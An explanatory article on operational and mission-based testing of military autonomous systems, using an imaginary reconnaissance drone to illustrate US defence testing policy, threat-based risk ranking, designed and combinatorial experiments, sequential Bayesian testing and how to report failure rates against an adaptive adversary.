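# Operational and mission-based testing of autonomous systems: how it finds weaknesses an adversary could exploit

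## What operational and mission-based testing is

Operational testing checks whether a system does its job in the conditions of use, with representative users, equipment and threats. Armed forces have long put aircraft, vehicles and missiles through such tests before buying them in large numbers. They now do the same with autonomous systems, which are machines that can choose and carry out actions toward a goal without continuous human control. One example is a drone that searches an area and picks its own route. Testers call this testing mission-based when they judge success by the whole mission rather than by the output of one component.

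One purpose of these tests is to find weaknesses before an adversary does. Most public material on the subject is American and military, so the official definitions used here are those of the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Other armed forces may define the terms differently.

### One drone, two kinds of test

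An imaginary reconnaissance drone has to fly along a road behind enemy lines, find military vehicles and send their positions to an artillery unit, which must fire before the vehicles move on.

Developmental testing comes first. It checks, usually under controlled conditions, whether a design works and meets its specification. Engineers fly the drone over trucks parked at surveyed positions and compare the positions it reports with the true ones. They measure how far the radio reaches, how long the battery lasts in the cold, and what share of the vehicles in a fixed set of photographs the recognition software finds. As far as they can, they change one thing at a time so they can find the cause of a wrong result. The operator may well have helped build the drone and know that it needs a restart after sitting in the sun.

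In the operational test, soldiers with only the ordinary training launch the drone from a wet field at the end of a night march. The trucks move, hide under trees and are mixed with decoys. A red team, which plays the adversary and tries to make the system fail, jams the radio for part of the flight. The evaluators count the missions in which an artillery unit receives a correct position in time to use it. If the drone finds every truck but the message reaches the artillery unit ten minutes late, the mission fails, even though the drone met its specification throughout.

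Scoring whole missions also shows how small failure rates in each step combine. Suppose a drone's mission has five steps (launch, navigate, find, identify, report) and the drone completes each one 95 per cent of the time. If the steps fail independently, the whole mission succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.77, so nearly one mission in four fails. This estimate may not hold when an enemy is present, because the 95 per cent figures came from tests without one and a single jammer may disrupt both navigation and reporting. Testers therefore have to fly the whole mission to learn how often it succeeds against an enemy.

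*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general rulebook for operational testing, defines the term more strictly than everyday usage does. The system tested must be the version that will go to the troops, or one representative of it. Typical military users must operate it in realistic combat conditions, against the full range of threats it is expected to face in its lifetime, including cyberattack, jamming and AI-based threats. Operational and developmental testing still overlap a good deal in practice. Under the same instruction, operational testers reuse developmental data where it is good enough, and they try to introduce realistic conditions early, when a redesign is still affordable.

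### Effectiveness, suitability and survivability

Operational testers report their findings under a few headings, and the words have narrower meanings than they do in ordinary speech.

Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions while an enemy interferes, other users crowd the airwaves and airspace, and regulations limit what the unit may use. Because effectiveness is judged for the whole unit, even an excellent drone could make a platoon less effective if it takes four soldiers away from other work.

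Operational suitability is how well the unit can keep the system in use in the field. It includes reliability, maintenance, transport, safety, training and the design of the controls.

Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can come through an attack and resume the mission. The Department of Defense divides it into susceptibility (how well the system avoids being seen or engaged), vulnerability (how a successful attack affects it) and recoverability (how well it resumes operating afterwards). Attacks include jamming and hacking as well as gunfire. A drone that loses its way for a minute under jamming and then finds the road again scores better than one that never finds it. Weapons are also assessed for lethality.

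An enemy can exploit a shortfall in any of these categories. Slow battery charging, for example, is a suitability problem, but an enemy who learns of it can send decoys down the road in the morning to drain the system's batteries, then send trucks in the afternoon while the batteries recharge.

In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports on such findings independently of the people who want the system. Congress created the office in 1983 because many members no longer trusted the armed services to test their own weapons realistically and report bad results candidly. DOT&E advises the Secretary of Defense and chooses which systems to oversee, while operational test agencies within the services run the tests. The Pentagon cut DOT&E's staff sharply in 2025.

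### The claim that such tests reduce exploitation

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) gives the fullest official description of the method for autonomous systems. It is mainly a guide to developmental testing and covers operational testing "for awareness". Its advice is not binding.

In operational and mission-based testing, testers place the autonomous system in an integrated mission with crewed and uncrewed equipment to see whether they all work together. They expose the system to the full range of threats. They also check that it can do what the mission requires. To meet those requirements, someone must settle the concept of operations, the plan for how the force will use the system, early enough for the designers to build to it.

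The guidebook recommends assessing the combined effects of threats as well as each threat alone. Suppose the drone steers by satellite signals and, when it loses them, by matching its camera's view to a map. Jamming alone has little effect because the drone can still use its camera, and smoke alone has little effect because it can still use satellite signals. Both together leave it with nothing to steer by, but a team that tested each threat separately would record two passes and miss this weakness.

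The Department of Defense says that operational and mission-based testing finds weaknesses in performance under realistic mission conditions, "reducing the likelihood of adversary exploitation". Testing reduces that likelihood only if the test includes the conditions in which a weakness appears, and somebody notices the weakness and sees that an enemy could create those conditions. The developers then have to fix it without introducing another, and the enemy must not have an equally easy alternative. The guidebook contains no data on how often all of this happens. The only further reading it lists on the method is the website of Orange Flag, an Air Force test event.

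The department acknowledges several limits. Realistic tests that involve many systems are expensive and take time to arrange. Settling the concept of operations early is hard when the technology is changing fast. Some adversarial conditions are also difficult to simulate, so the threat representation (the equipment, people and software that stand in for the enemy's real capabilities) may be incomplete. This last limit most weakens the claim that testing finds weaknesses an adversary could exploit, because a weakness that only a threat missing from the test would have exposed stays hidden.

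The guidebook lists finding vulnerabilities early as a benefit of the method, yet it gives the primary outcome as a final evaluation of the integrated system. These can both be true if mission-based tests start early and recur, which the department's advice on continuous testing favours. A single test at the end would mostly find problems that are expensive to fix. The department does not rely on this method alone, since it is one of thirteen that the guidebook recommends against exploitable vulnerabilities.

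### What changes when there is no operator

Jamming and deception are much older than autonomous systems, and crewed aircraft have always had weaknesses. With autonomy, the system has to handle these problems instead of a human crew.

A pilot whose navigation display shows a lake, and who looks down and sees forest, will stop trusting the display. The Department of Defense calls this the operator's "sanity check" and warns that it may be absent when a system runs with little or no human oversight. An autonomous aircraft can compare its sensors with one another too, but only in the ways that its designers provided for or its training happened to produce. Testers therefore have to test a judgement that, in a crewed aircraft, they could largely take for granted. Human judgement is no gold standard, of course, and decoys have fooled plenty of crews. But crews differ, and a trick that works on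 one may fail on the next, whereas a hundred drones with the same software are likely to fall for the same trick. An enemy who finds it has more to gain. (The defender gains something as well, since one software update may repair all hundred.)

A further difficulty is that much of an autonomous system's behaviour now comes from machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from examples. In older systems, programmers wrote the decision rules, and a reviewer could read them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of autonomous systems, describes learned models as having strong dependencies on operating conditions that are difficult to anticipate. A model may fail in undocumented conditions within the system's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. Small, deliberate changes to the input can be enough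 to cause such a failure, and testers can look for these weaknesses only by trying cases.

An enemy can also target links and sensors, for example by disrupting a data link, blocking it entirely or feeding it false information. A drone that loses its signal can detect the loss and switch to another behaviour. Deception is worse because the drone receives plausible information and carries on as normal. Its logs may show no fault while it flies to the wrong place, which is one reason for testers to record the true situation independently.

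According to the guidebook, the problem is most severe when effectiveness depends heavily on the data link, the training data were limited or synthetic, there are few backups, and nobody is monitoring. The guidebook says that neglecting the problem results in systems that appear effective in early, tightly controlled tests of their parts but are ineffective in realistic conditions. This is the document's best argument for operational testing. But the Department of Defense adds that few proven techniques exist for testing these vulnerabilities, so even realistic tests may miss them.

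### Failures, weaknesses and exploitable weaknesses

Test reports record many problems, but an enemy could use only some of them. The imaginary drone can illustrate both kinds.

A failure is an event, such as a drone crashing because a connector shakes loose on one flight. The mission is lost, and if the cause was one badly fitted connector, testers can learn nothing more about the enemy from the crash.

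A weakness is a lasting property of the system, or of the way people use it, that makes failure more likely in some conditions. An example is drone recognition software that misses most vehicles when there are raindrops on the lens. This will cause missions to fail every wet week, but an enemy cannot trigger the failures by making it rain.

A weakness is exploitable if an adversary could find it, trigger it at will and use it to make the mission fail, all at an acceptable expense and risk. For example, a drone monitoring a road might return home after thirty seconds without radio contact. An enemy with a jammer who has watched a few flights could then send the drone home whenever a convoy needs to use the road.

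The engineers built in that last behaviour as a safety measure. In the developmental test they cut the radio, the drone came home, and they recorded a pass. An exploitable weakness can therefore exist without any component failing, and a team that looks only among its recorded failures will miss some of the weaknesses most useful to an adversary. Scoring by mission reveals this one because the trucks got through.

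The boundaries are not sharp. An enemy willing to move only in the rain can make some use of the raindrop problem, and how easy to produce or well timed a trigger has to be is a matter of judgement. The Department of Defense's general instruction defines a vulnerability as a weakness in design or tactics that "an actor or event could exploit or trigger" to cause injuries or degrade performance. That definition includes events such as rainstorms, which is sensible for safety work, where it hardly matters who caused the accident. But it leaves open whether an enemy could produce the effect on demand, and what that would take.

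### The manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems

DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024, the same day as the general instruction, and adds duties specific to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Most concretely, testers must keep an independent test dataset that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the development data. The dataset must resemble real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include cases unlike those in the training data.

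Testers must also evaluate the model within the complete system and with its users, and determine what its errors and vulnerabilities would lead to. They assess whether users can predict the system's actions and can recognise and react to unexpected ones. This partly tests whether any sanity check on the system remains. Program managers must give testers access to training data and technical details of the model, and must set criteria for retesting the system once it is in service.

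The Department of Defense's most explicit requirement for adversarial testing falls under live fire testing, which exposes systems to real attacks or approved substitutes. These tests must include data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), evasion (deceiving the model so that it gives wrong results), and interrogation and extraction (drawing information out of it). Plans for operational tests must separately account for conditions, including malicious ones, that could push the system outside its expected limits. Whether systems ever face these attacks during a complete mission will depend on how well test teams combine the two kinds of test.

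The December 2024 text of the manual excludes large areas of AI: reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error), generative AI (which produces text, images or plans) and "other advanced types of AI". It focuses on supervised learning, or training on labelled examples, which the department considers the area with the most mature test procedures. The department promises to extend the manual when procedures for the other types mature. Even so, the manual already requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, a fault that people associate chiefly with generative models. A drone that learned to manoeuvre by trial and error, or one that takes its plan from an AI agent, still needs an operational test under the general instruction, but the manual gives its testers no AI-specific procedures to follow.

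### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue revision

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is older and applies only to weapons. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012, and it was last updated in January 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from a human operator. The reconnaissance drone doesn't meet that definition, but it would if it carried a warhead and could choose its own targets.

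Senior officials must review and approve such a weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive requires repeated cyber testing and realistic developmental and operational testing, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. After fielding, the responsible service must watch for changes in the design or operating environment that call for new tests, so that the weapon continues to "resist interference by unauthorized parties". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process.

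The directive also requires that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that this phrase has no formal or agreed definition. That makes it hard to test, because a test team needs a criterion it can score. The right level does vary with the situation, which is how US diplomats have defended the vagueness. The article also describes drones that are technically able to run a whole attack, though operators reportedly approve each strike themselves. A change of policy can remove that approval without any change to the code, and the earlier test results would then describe a different system.

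Pressure to revise the directive grew during 2026. At a Senate hearing in May, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, agreed that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", Military Times reported. The administration was then seeking $55 billion for the Pentagon group that develops these weapons, up from $225 million. On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* records, a review every year after that. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. There was still no public sign of one by early December, although the department could have signed a revision without publishing it.

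In a June 2026 letter, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, because an incident could lead a host country to restrict or withdraw American access, bases or overflight rights. An adversary could cause such an incident without making the mission fail, so a test that scored only the mission would record a success. For example, the drone could find its convoy and the guns could hit it, but the enemy would gain more from one strike in the wrong place along the way than it lost in trucks.

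## Choosing the missions, the conditions and the number of trials

A test team can run only a limited number of missions, so it has to choose among them. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) describe four steps for doing this in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres. Testers identify the tasks the system has to do, decide on measurable outcomes for those tasks, list the conditions likely to affect the outcomes, and pick test points, or combinations of conditions to try. The points should let them infer how the system performs across all the conditions, including combinations they never tested. Porter and colleagues argue that autonomy doesn't change the four steps but makes the usual techniques for each one less effective.

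### A drone, a parked vehicle and a jammer

Testers usually draw missions from existing sources. Under *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general instruction on operational testing, they derive scenarios from the concept of operations, from mission threads (end-to-end descriptions of how forces carry out a mission) and from the lists of essential tasks that units train for. Mission engineers may have already done part of this work. According to the Department's guide to mission engineering, they study how changes in systems, threats, plans or surroundings affect a mission's outcome, and testers can reuse their breakdown of the mission.

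The example here is a simpler version of the imaginary reconnaissance drone. It takes off, searches a few square kilometres for one parked vehicle, reports the vehicle's position by radio and flies back, choosing its own route. An enemy may jam its satellite navigation, its radio or both. As before, the drone falls back on its camera and a stored map when it loses satellite signals.

| Task | Done when | Depends on |
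|---|---|---|
| Launch | The drone is airborne within 10 minutes of the order | Crew, battery, wind |
| Search | The camera has passed over the whole area | Satellite signals, or camera and stored map |
| Find | The software marks the vehicle and nothing else | Camera, light, recognition software |
| Report | A position within 20 metres of the true one reaches the user within 5 minutes | Satellite signals or map, radio, the user's display |
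| Return | The drone lands within 50 metres of its launch point | Satellite signals or map, battery |

The right-hand column is the most useful for finding weaknesses. Satellite navigation appears in three rows, so an enemy who disrupts it may spoil three tasks at once. The stored map appears in the same three rows, and the drone falls back on it when satellite signals are lost.

An engineer cannot make the decisions in the middle column alone. For example, if the drone reports the right position and then crashes on the way home, a commander with forty cheap drones might count the mission as a success, while a commander with only two might not. The team has to settle this with the users before the first flight, because afterwards everyone will know which answer makes the drone look better, and that could bias the choice. The team can also record the result under both definitions of success.

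A drone can meet its specification and still fail its mission, so engineers' own measures are a poor substitute for a definition of mission success. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends revising the measures as ideas about the mission evolve. The Department of Defense also points out in its guidebook on autonomous systems that reaching the right end state may not be enough if the system gets in the way of allies or bystanders. The team would therefore add a rule about airspace to the definition of success, so that a drone does not count as successful if it finds the vehicle by flying through a friendly helicopter's airspace.

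Testers also lose information if they record only success or failure. Suppose the report arrives after one minute in an undisturbed mission and after four minutes and fifty seconds in a jammed one. Both missions succeed, but the times show that jamming used up nearly all the margin. Porter and colleagues call for better ways to measure intermediate degrees of mission success.

### Ranking the risks

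The breakdown shows what the mission depends on, and the team then has to decide which of those dependencies to test in flight. The US military does this with a mission-based risk assessment, a structured review of a mission's essential functions and the ways an enemy might disrupt them. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) requires test teams to use one to set the scope of operational and live fire tests and to decide which components and systems to test first.

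The assessment starts with a detailed description of the mission and its surroundings and an analysis of which functions are critical. The team adds a description of the system (software, hardware, data flows, interfaces, maintenance and known vulnerabilities) and intelligence on current and emerging threats. When intelligence on a particular enemy system is lacking, the Department of Defense advises assessing families of similar threats instead. Users, defenders, maintainers, developers and engineers contribute to the assessment. It produces a set of attack scenarios and recommends remedies, mitigations and tests for each.

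For the drone, one scenario might be losing satellite signals over an open snowfield. The camera sees only white and the stored map doesn't help, so the drone could fail to search, report or return. A well-placed jammer could cause this, and nobody knows what the navigation software will do, so the team ranks the scenario near the top and gives it its own test flights. In another scenario, the launch crew loads last month's map. That could spoil the mission just as badly, but an enemy can hardly arrange it and a line on the crew's checklist deals with it, so the team assigns no flights to it.

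The same reasoning applies earlier in a system's life. Under the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), developmental testers use a cyber version of the assessment to guide their search for exploitable vulnerabilities in components, whole systems and groups of systems.

A ranking like this contains only what its contributors thought of, which is presumably why the Department of Defense wants so many kinds of people to contribute. The department also requires teams to update the assessment at every acquisition decision and while the system is in service, and expects them to validate it with live and simulated results. If the drone crosses the snowfield easily but gets lost over a ploughed field, the ranking was wrong and the next round of flights should change.

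### Eight factors and 6,561 combinations

A factor is a condition that testers vary, such as light, and a level is one of the values it takes, such as dusk. The drone team might choose eight factors with three levels each.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Day | Dusk | Night |
| Weather | Clear | Rain | Fog |
| Ground | Woodland | Farmland | Snowfield |
| Netting over the vehicle | None | Partial | Full |
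| Decoys nearby | None | One | Five |
| Satellite signals | Clear | Jammed at times | Jammed throughout |
| Radio | Clear | Jammed at times | Jammed near the vehicle |
| Crew | Rested | Tired | Newly trained |

This gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. At ten flights a day with no days off, the team would need almost 22 months to fly each one once, and the developers would have changed the software several times by then. One flight per combination would also be too few, because a drone that fails half the time under a given combination may well succeed on its only attempt.

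A list of eight is also very short. For weather alone, the Department of Defense names temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, wind, currents, sun angle and visibility. Terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces add many more, and the department puts the total at billions to trillions of combinations. Each new factor with three levels triples the number of combinations, so twenty such factors give about 3.5 billion.

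Choosing the levels also takes judgement. "Night" is a broad level, since it covers both a full moon over snow and an overcast night in a wood. Radio jamming from take-off to landing would be a bad level for this test, because the report could never arrive and every such flight would fail regardless of the other seven factors.

### Designed experiments

A designed experiment changes several factors together, rather than one at a time, following a plan that still lets the testers separate their effects.

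Three of the drone's factors have two levels each: day or night, woodland or snowfield, and satellite signals clear or jammed. The team flies each of the eight combinations once. It compares the four jammed flights with the other four to see the effect of jamming, then regroups the same eight flights into night and day to see the effect of darkness. Every flight is used in all three comparisons. A team that changed one factor at a time would need sixteen flights to make comparisons of the same size: four in the basic condition and four more for each change.

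The larger gain is in finding interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose the drone's true success rates are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Signals clear | Signals jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Woodland | 95% | 90% |
| Snowfield | 94% | 20% |

A team that starts with clear signals over woodland and changes one condition at a time would find that snow lowers the success rate by one percentage point and jamming lowers it by five. The team would then expect the drone to succeed about 89 per cent of the time with both, but it would actually succeed only 20 per cent of the time. The designed experiment would reveal this because it includes flights with both snow and jamming.

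US defence regulations require testers to use statistical methods of this kind. The Department of Defense says these methods require extra planning time and people with statistical training, and that the plan must cover practical limits on randomising the trials and controlling the factors. Randomising the order of flights matters because crews improve with practice and the weather changes. If all the jammed flights come last, the crews' practice will make jamming look less harmful than it is. But testers can't schedule conditions such as fog, so real designs compromise between full randomisation and what is practical.

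Testing every combination of all eight factors takes 256 flights, even with only two levels each. Statisticians reduce this number by choosing a fraction of the combinations to fly, which works if interactions among many factors at once are small enough to ignore. That assumption is usually fair for the range of a radio or the braking distance of a truck, but it is less safe for software that learned its behaviour from examples.

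### Covering every pair of levels in fifteen flights

Combinatorial testing makes sure that certain combinations of factor levels occur at least once, a more modest goal than measuring the effect of each factor. The Department of Defense names the technique in its manual on AI-enabled systems and defines its aim as systematically testing all possible interactions of the inputs. For the drone, that would mean testing all 6,561 combinations, so in practice testers stop at covering every combination of levels for any two factors, or any three.

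Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of levels, which makes 252 pairs of levels to cover. One flight covers 28 of them, so no plan can need fewer than nine flights. Fifteen are enough:

| Flight | Light | Weather | Ground | Netting | Decoys | Satellite | Radio | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
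| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
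| 14 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The plan is easy to check. In flights 1 to 9, any two of the left-hand four factors show all nine pairs of levels, and the right-hand four columns are a copy of the left-hand four. That takes care of every pair except those between a factor and its own copy, such as light and decoys, which always have equal levels in those nine flights. Flights 10 to 15 supply the unequal ones. (Cleverer constructions save a flight or two.)

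Using fifteen flights instead of 6,561 assumes that most serious failures depend on only one condition or a combination of two. The plan can't rule out failures that need three, because fifteen flights can cover at most 840 of the 1,512 combinations of three levels.

Covering a pair of conditions once also doesn't guarantee that the team will see the failure it causes. Only flight 3 combines a snowfield with satellite jamming throughout. If the drone fails 80 per cent of the time in that condition, there is a one in five chance that flight 3 goes well and the team marks the pair as covered. If flight 3 goes badly, the cause could also be the fog, the tired crew or the jammed radio, so the team would have to fly the mission again several times, removing one condition each time. A covering plan is therefore good for finding possible causes of failure with few flights, and a designed experiment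 is better for measuring how much each condition matters.

### The state-space problem

The eight factors describe the world outside the drone. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, another IDA paper, also count the machine's internal state. The machine's behaviour depends on its current inputs, the contents of its memory, the context of the mission and the courses of action open to it. Two flights in the same weather over the same ground can end differently because the drone built up a different picture of its surroundings each time. The number of combinations grows so fast, a problem known as state-space explosion, that Sparrow and colleagues conclude nobody could ever test even a representative sample.

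They argue that testers must know how often each combination will occur in use to draw a representative sample, and that for autonomous systems those frequencies are likely to be unknown "even in the absence of an adversary". They also argue that the system's responses are too complex and nonlinear for designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. Test flights at noon and at dusk can help testers predict performance at four in the afternoon if performance changes gradually between those times. But a recognition model might do well at both times and fail for twenty minutes in between, when the sun is low behind the vehicle.

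The Department of Defense sounds more hopeful in its later 2025 guidebook, which calls adequate coverage the most important challenge that statistical test design can address. Its position is still close to that of Sparrow and colleagues, since the department promises an efficient use of trials and they deny only that there can be a guarantee. A team will learn more from a few dozen well-chosen flights than from a few dozen haphazard ones, but it can't assume that the system is safe in the untested conditions between them. Simulation can supply far more trials, but they are only as good as the model behind them.

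Sparrow and colleagues accept that ordinary testing works for some systems that make decisions, such as anti-lock brakes, which apply a simple threshold to a well-understood sensor. For harder systems, they recommend searching the state space efficiently for problem areas, though they concede this may not be enough. They would combine the search with instruments that show whether a bad decision began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. This information matters for test design because, as Porter and colleagues argue, testers who cannot tell how a system reaches its decisions cannot infer what it would do in scenarios they have not tried.

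### Testing in sequence

Both IDA papers lean against fixing the full list of flights at the start. In sequential testing, the team uses the results so far to decide what to try next.

The Department of Defense recommends starting with single components, such as the recognition software and its camera. Testers first run large batches of cheap trials on these components to find roughly where performance begins to break down. They then make the expensive, realistic flights under conditions near that boundary, because a trial yields little evidence when its result is predictable. If the drone always finds an uncovered vehicle at noon in clear weather, a fortieth demonstration adds little. When the realistic flights disagree with the cheap trials, the usual cause is a flaw in the assumptions behind the cheap ones. The team corrects the flaw, repeats the affected trials and begins another cycle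 with more of the system included.

The general instruction recommends Bayesian methods for this, meaning methods that start from a stated degree of belief and revise it with each result. Suppose the drone team thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the drone has the snowfield weakness. If it has the weakness, it will fail in 80 per cent of flights that stage the condition, and if it hasn't, it will never fail in them. After one successful flight the probability that the weakness exists is

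(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08.

After two flights it is below 0.02, and the team might reasonably move on to another scenario. A fixed plan of ten flights over the snowfield would have required eight more.

The saving depends on the assumptions. If the weakness causes failure in only 20 per cent of staged flights, two successes lower the probability from 30 per cent to about 22, and moving on would be rash. The starting figure of 30 per cent is a judgement on which a test team and a manufacturer may differ, so it should be in the written plan, where others can dispute it. The plan should also state the rule for stopping. A team that stops when its success rate first reaches 90 per cent will report a flattering figure, because the running rate fluctuates by chance.

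### What thirty missions without a failure show

A commander will eventually ask how often the drone will fail. Suppose the team flies 30 missions that resemble expected use and the drone succeeds in all of them.

A drone that succeeds in 30 missions in a row can still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails in a share *p* of missions, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This equals 0.05 when *p* = 0.095, so a drone that fails in 9.5 per cent of its missions would still produce 30 straight successes one time in twenty. Statisticians call 9.5 per cent the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at that level of confidence. A single failure in the 30 missions would raise the bound to about 15 per cent.

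| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The last row shows why Sparrow and colleagues look to the way armed forces approve equipment that contains explosives. For such equipment, the tolerable chance of a catastrophe is typically below one in a million. No affordable number of trials could demonstrate a chance that low, so analysts build an argument from all the available evidence instead.

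These calculations also assume that the missions are independent and resemble real use. Thirty flights on one calm afternoon with the same crew are closer to one trial repeated thirty times than to thirty independent trials. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in which the team flew. If the tests included no jamming, the 9.5 per cent bound applies only to missions without jamming.

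### Rare by chance, common by design

For illustration, suppose the drone loses satellite signals over open snow by chance in 2 per cent of missions, and that it then fails 80 per cent of the time. Ignoring other causes of failure, 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, or 1.6 per cent, of missions would fail because of this condition. Most commanders would accept that failure rate.

Thirty random missions would probably not reveal it either. The chance of seeing at least one such failure is 1 − 0.984³⁰, or about 38 per cent. There is a 55 per cent chance that the condition would not occur in any of the thirty missions, and the logs would then contain no evidence of the problem.

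Now suppose the team stages the condition by sending the drone over a snowfield and cutting off its satellite signals there. Each such flight fails with probability 0.8, so the chance of at least one failure in three flights is 1 − 0.2³, or 99 per cent. The team would need about 300 random missions to have the same chance.

An enemy can stage the condition too. The overall failure rate of 1.6 per cent assumes that the condition arises in 2 per cent of missions, which holds only while nobody is trying to change that share. Against an enemy who can create the condition at will, the drone fails in 80 per cent of missions, even though its behaviour over snow is the same.

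If condition *i* occurs in a share *wᵢ* of missions and causes failure in a share *fᵢ* of those, the overall failure rate is a weighted average, the sum of all the products *wᵢfᵢ*. Testing against nature estimates this rate using the weights that result from weather, terrain and accidents. An adversary chooses the weights, and one with complete freedom would make the condition with the largest *fᵢ* occur in every mission.

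Few adversaries have complete freedom. One with a single jammer and ten possible routes to watch might jam the drone on one mission in ten, which would make the failure rate 8 per cent. That is still five times the peacetime figure, and the average may understate the harm because it treats every mission as equally important. An enemy could leave the drone alone for a month, then jam it on the one night when the vehicles move, and achieve its whole aim while barely changing the failure rate.

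### Representative sampling and directed search

The team therefore needs two kinds of flights. It can estimate how often the drone succeeds in ordinary use by flying representative missions, in which each condition occurs about as often as the unit expects to meet it. To find weaknesses, the team needs a directed search, which deliberately tests the drone where failure seems likely.

Representative missions and directed searches cannot replace each other. Representative missions seldom include the rare conditions that an enemy might exploit, as the 38 per cent shows. A directed search tests little else, so it doesn't show how the drone performs on a normal day, and a commander who saw only those results might reject a useful machine.

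The search also depends on testers thinking of the right conditions. The three staged flights were so efficient because somebody had already thought of snowfields. Testers are very unlikely to stage a condition that nobody has thought of, while random missions, though inefficient, have some chance of encountering it. Covering plans help because they combine conditions that nobody suspected of interacting. The Department of Defense also recommends iterative adversarial tests, which systematically probe the state space for weaknesses, and a red team will try things that planners would not.

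Porter and colleagues warn in particular against testing only with static, well-defined exploits, because adversaries adapt and a complete list of scenarios may be out of date within months. They suggest comparing how fast an adversary can develop new ways to exploit the system with how fast its owners can counter them. The drone team would therefore leave some flights unassigned until the earlier results are in.

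With 60 flights, the team might fly 30 representative missions, use 15 for the covering plan, stage three scenarios three times each and hold six flights in reserve. This split is only an example. Three flights of a scenario are very likely to reveal a weakness that causes failure 80 per cent of the time. If the weakness causes failure only 30 per cent of the time, three flights have about a one in three chance of missing it, and the team would need nine for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A team worried about weaknesses that only sometimes cause failure should stage fewer scenarios and repeat each one more times.

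### Why the two sets of results stay apart

A failure rate that combines representative missions with deliberately staged conditions can be misleading. Suppose the drone succeeded in all 30 representative missions. After seeing trouble over the snowfield, the team staged that condition ten times in all and recorded eight failures. The combined failure rate would be eight in 40 flights, or 20 per cent.

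The drone fails far less often than the pooled rate of 20 per cent in ordinary use, and far more often against an enemy with a well-placed jammer. The pooled rate depends on the team's decision to fly 30 missions of one kind and ten of the other. If the team flew another 100 ordinary missions without a failure, the rate would fall below 6 per cent, but the drone would be just as easy to defeat. A contractor could therefore improve the score by flying more ordinary missions during a few weeks of fine weather. Pooling can also make a good system look bad, because the failure rate rises as a team looks harder for weaknesses.

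Testers can legitimately combine the results by weighting each by how often its condition occurs, as survey statisticians routinely do. Weighting zero failures in ordinary conditions at 98 per cent and eight in ten over the snowfield at 2 per cent gives the earlier estimate of 1.6 per cent. This requires trustworthy weights, though, and Sparrow and colleagues doubt that anyone has them for autonomous systems. The result is also an average over conditions that nobody is manipulating, so a commander who expects a capable enemy needs to know the 80 per cent failure rate over the snowfield too.

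To keep the results apart, the team has to record its reason for each flight when it chooses the flight. Otherwise, someone reading a log entry such as "snowfield, signals lost, mission failed" can't tell whether the condition arose by chance or the team created it. These records matter even more when testers reuse data from earlier trials. The Department of Defense requires a formal scoring process before developmental data can count towards an operational evaluation, and that would be a natural place to record the reason for each flight.

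The drone's report would then include two findings. It had no failures in 30 representative missions, so its failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. When it lost satellite signals over open snow, it failed in eight flights out of ten.

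## Representing the enemy

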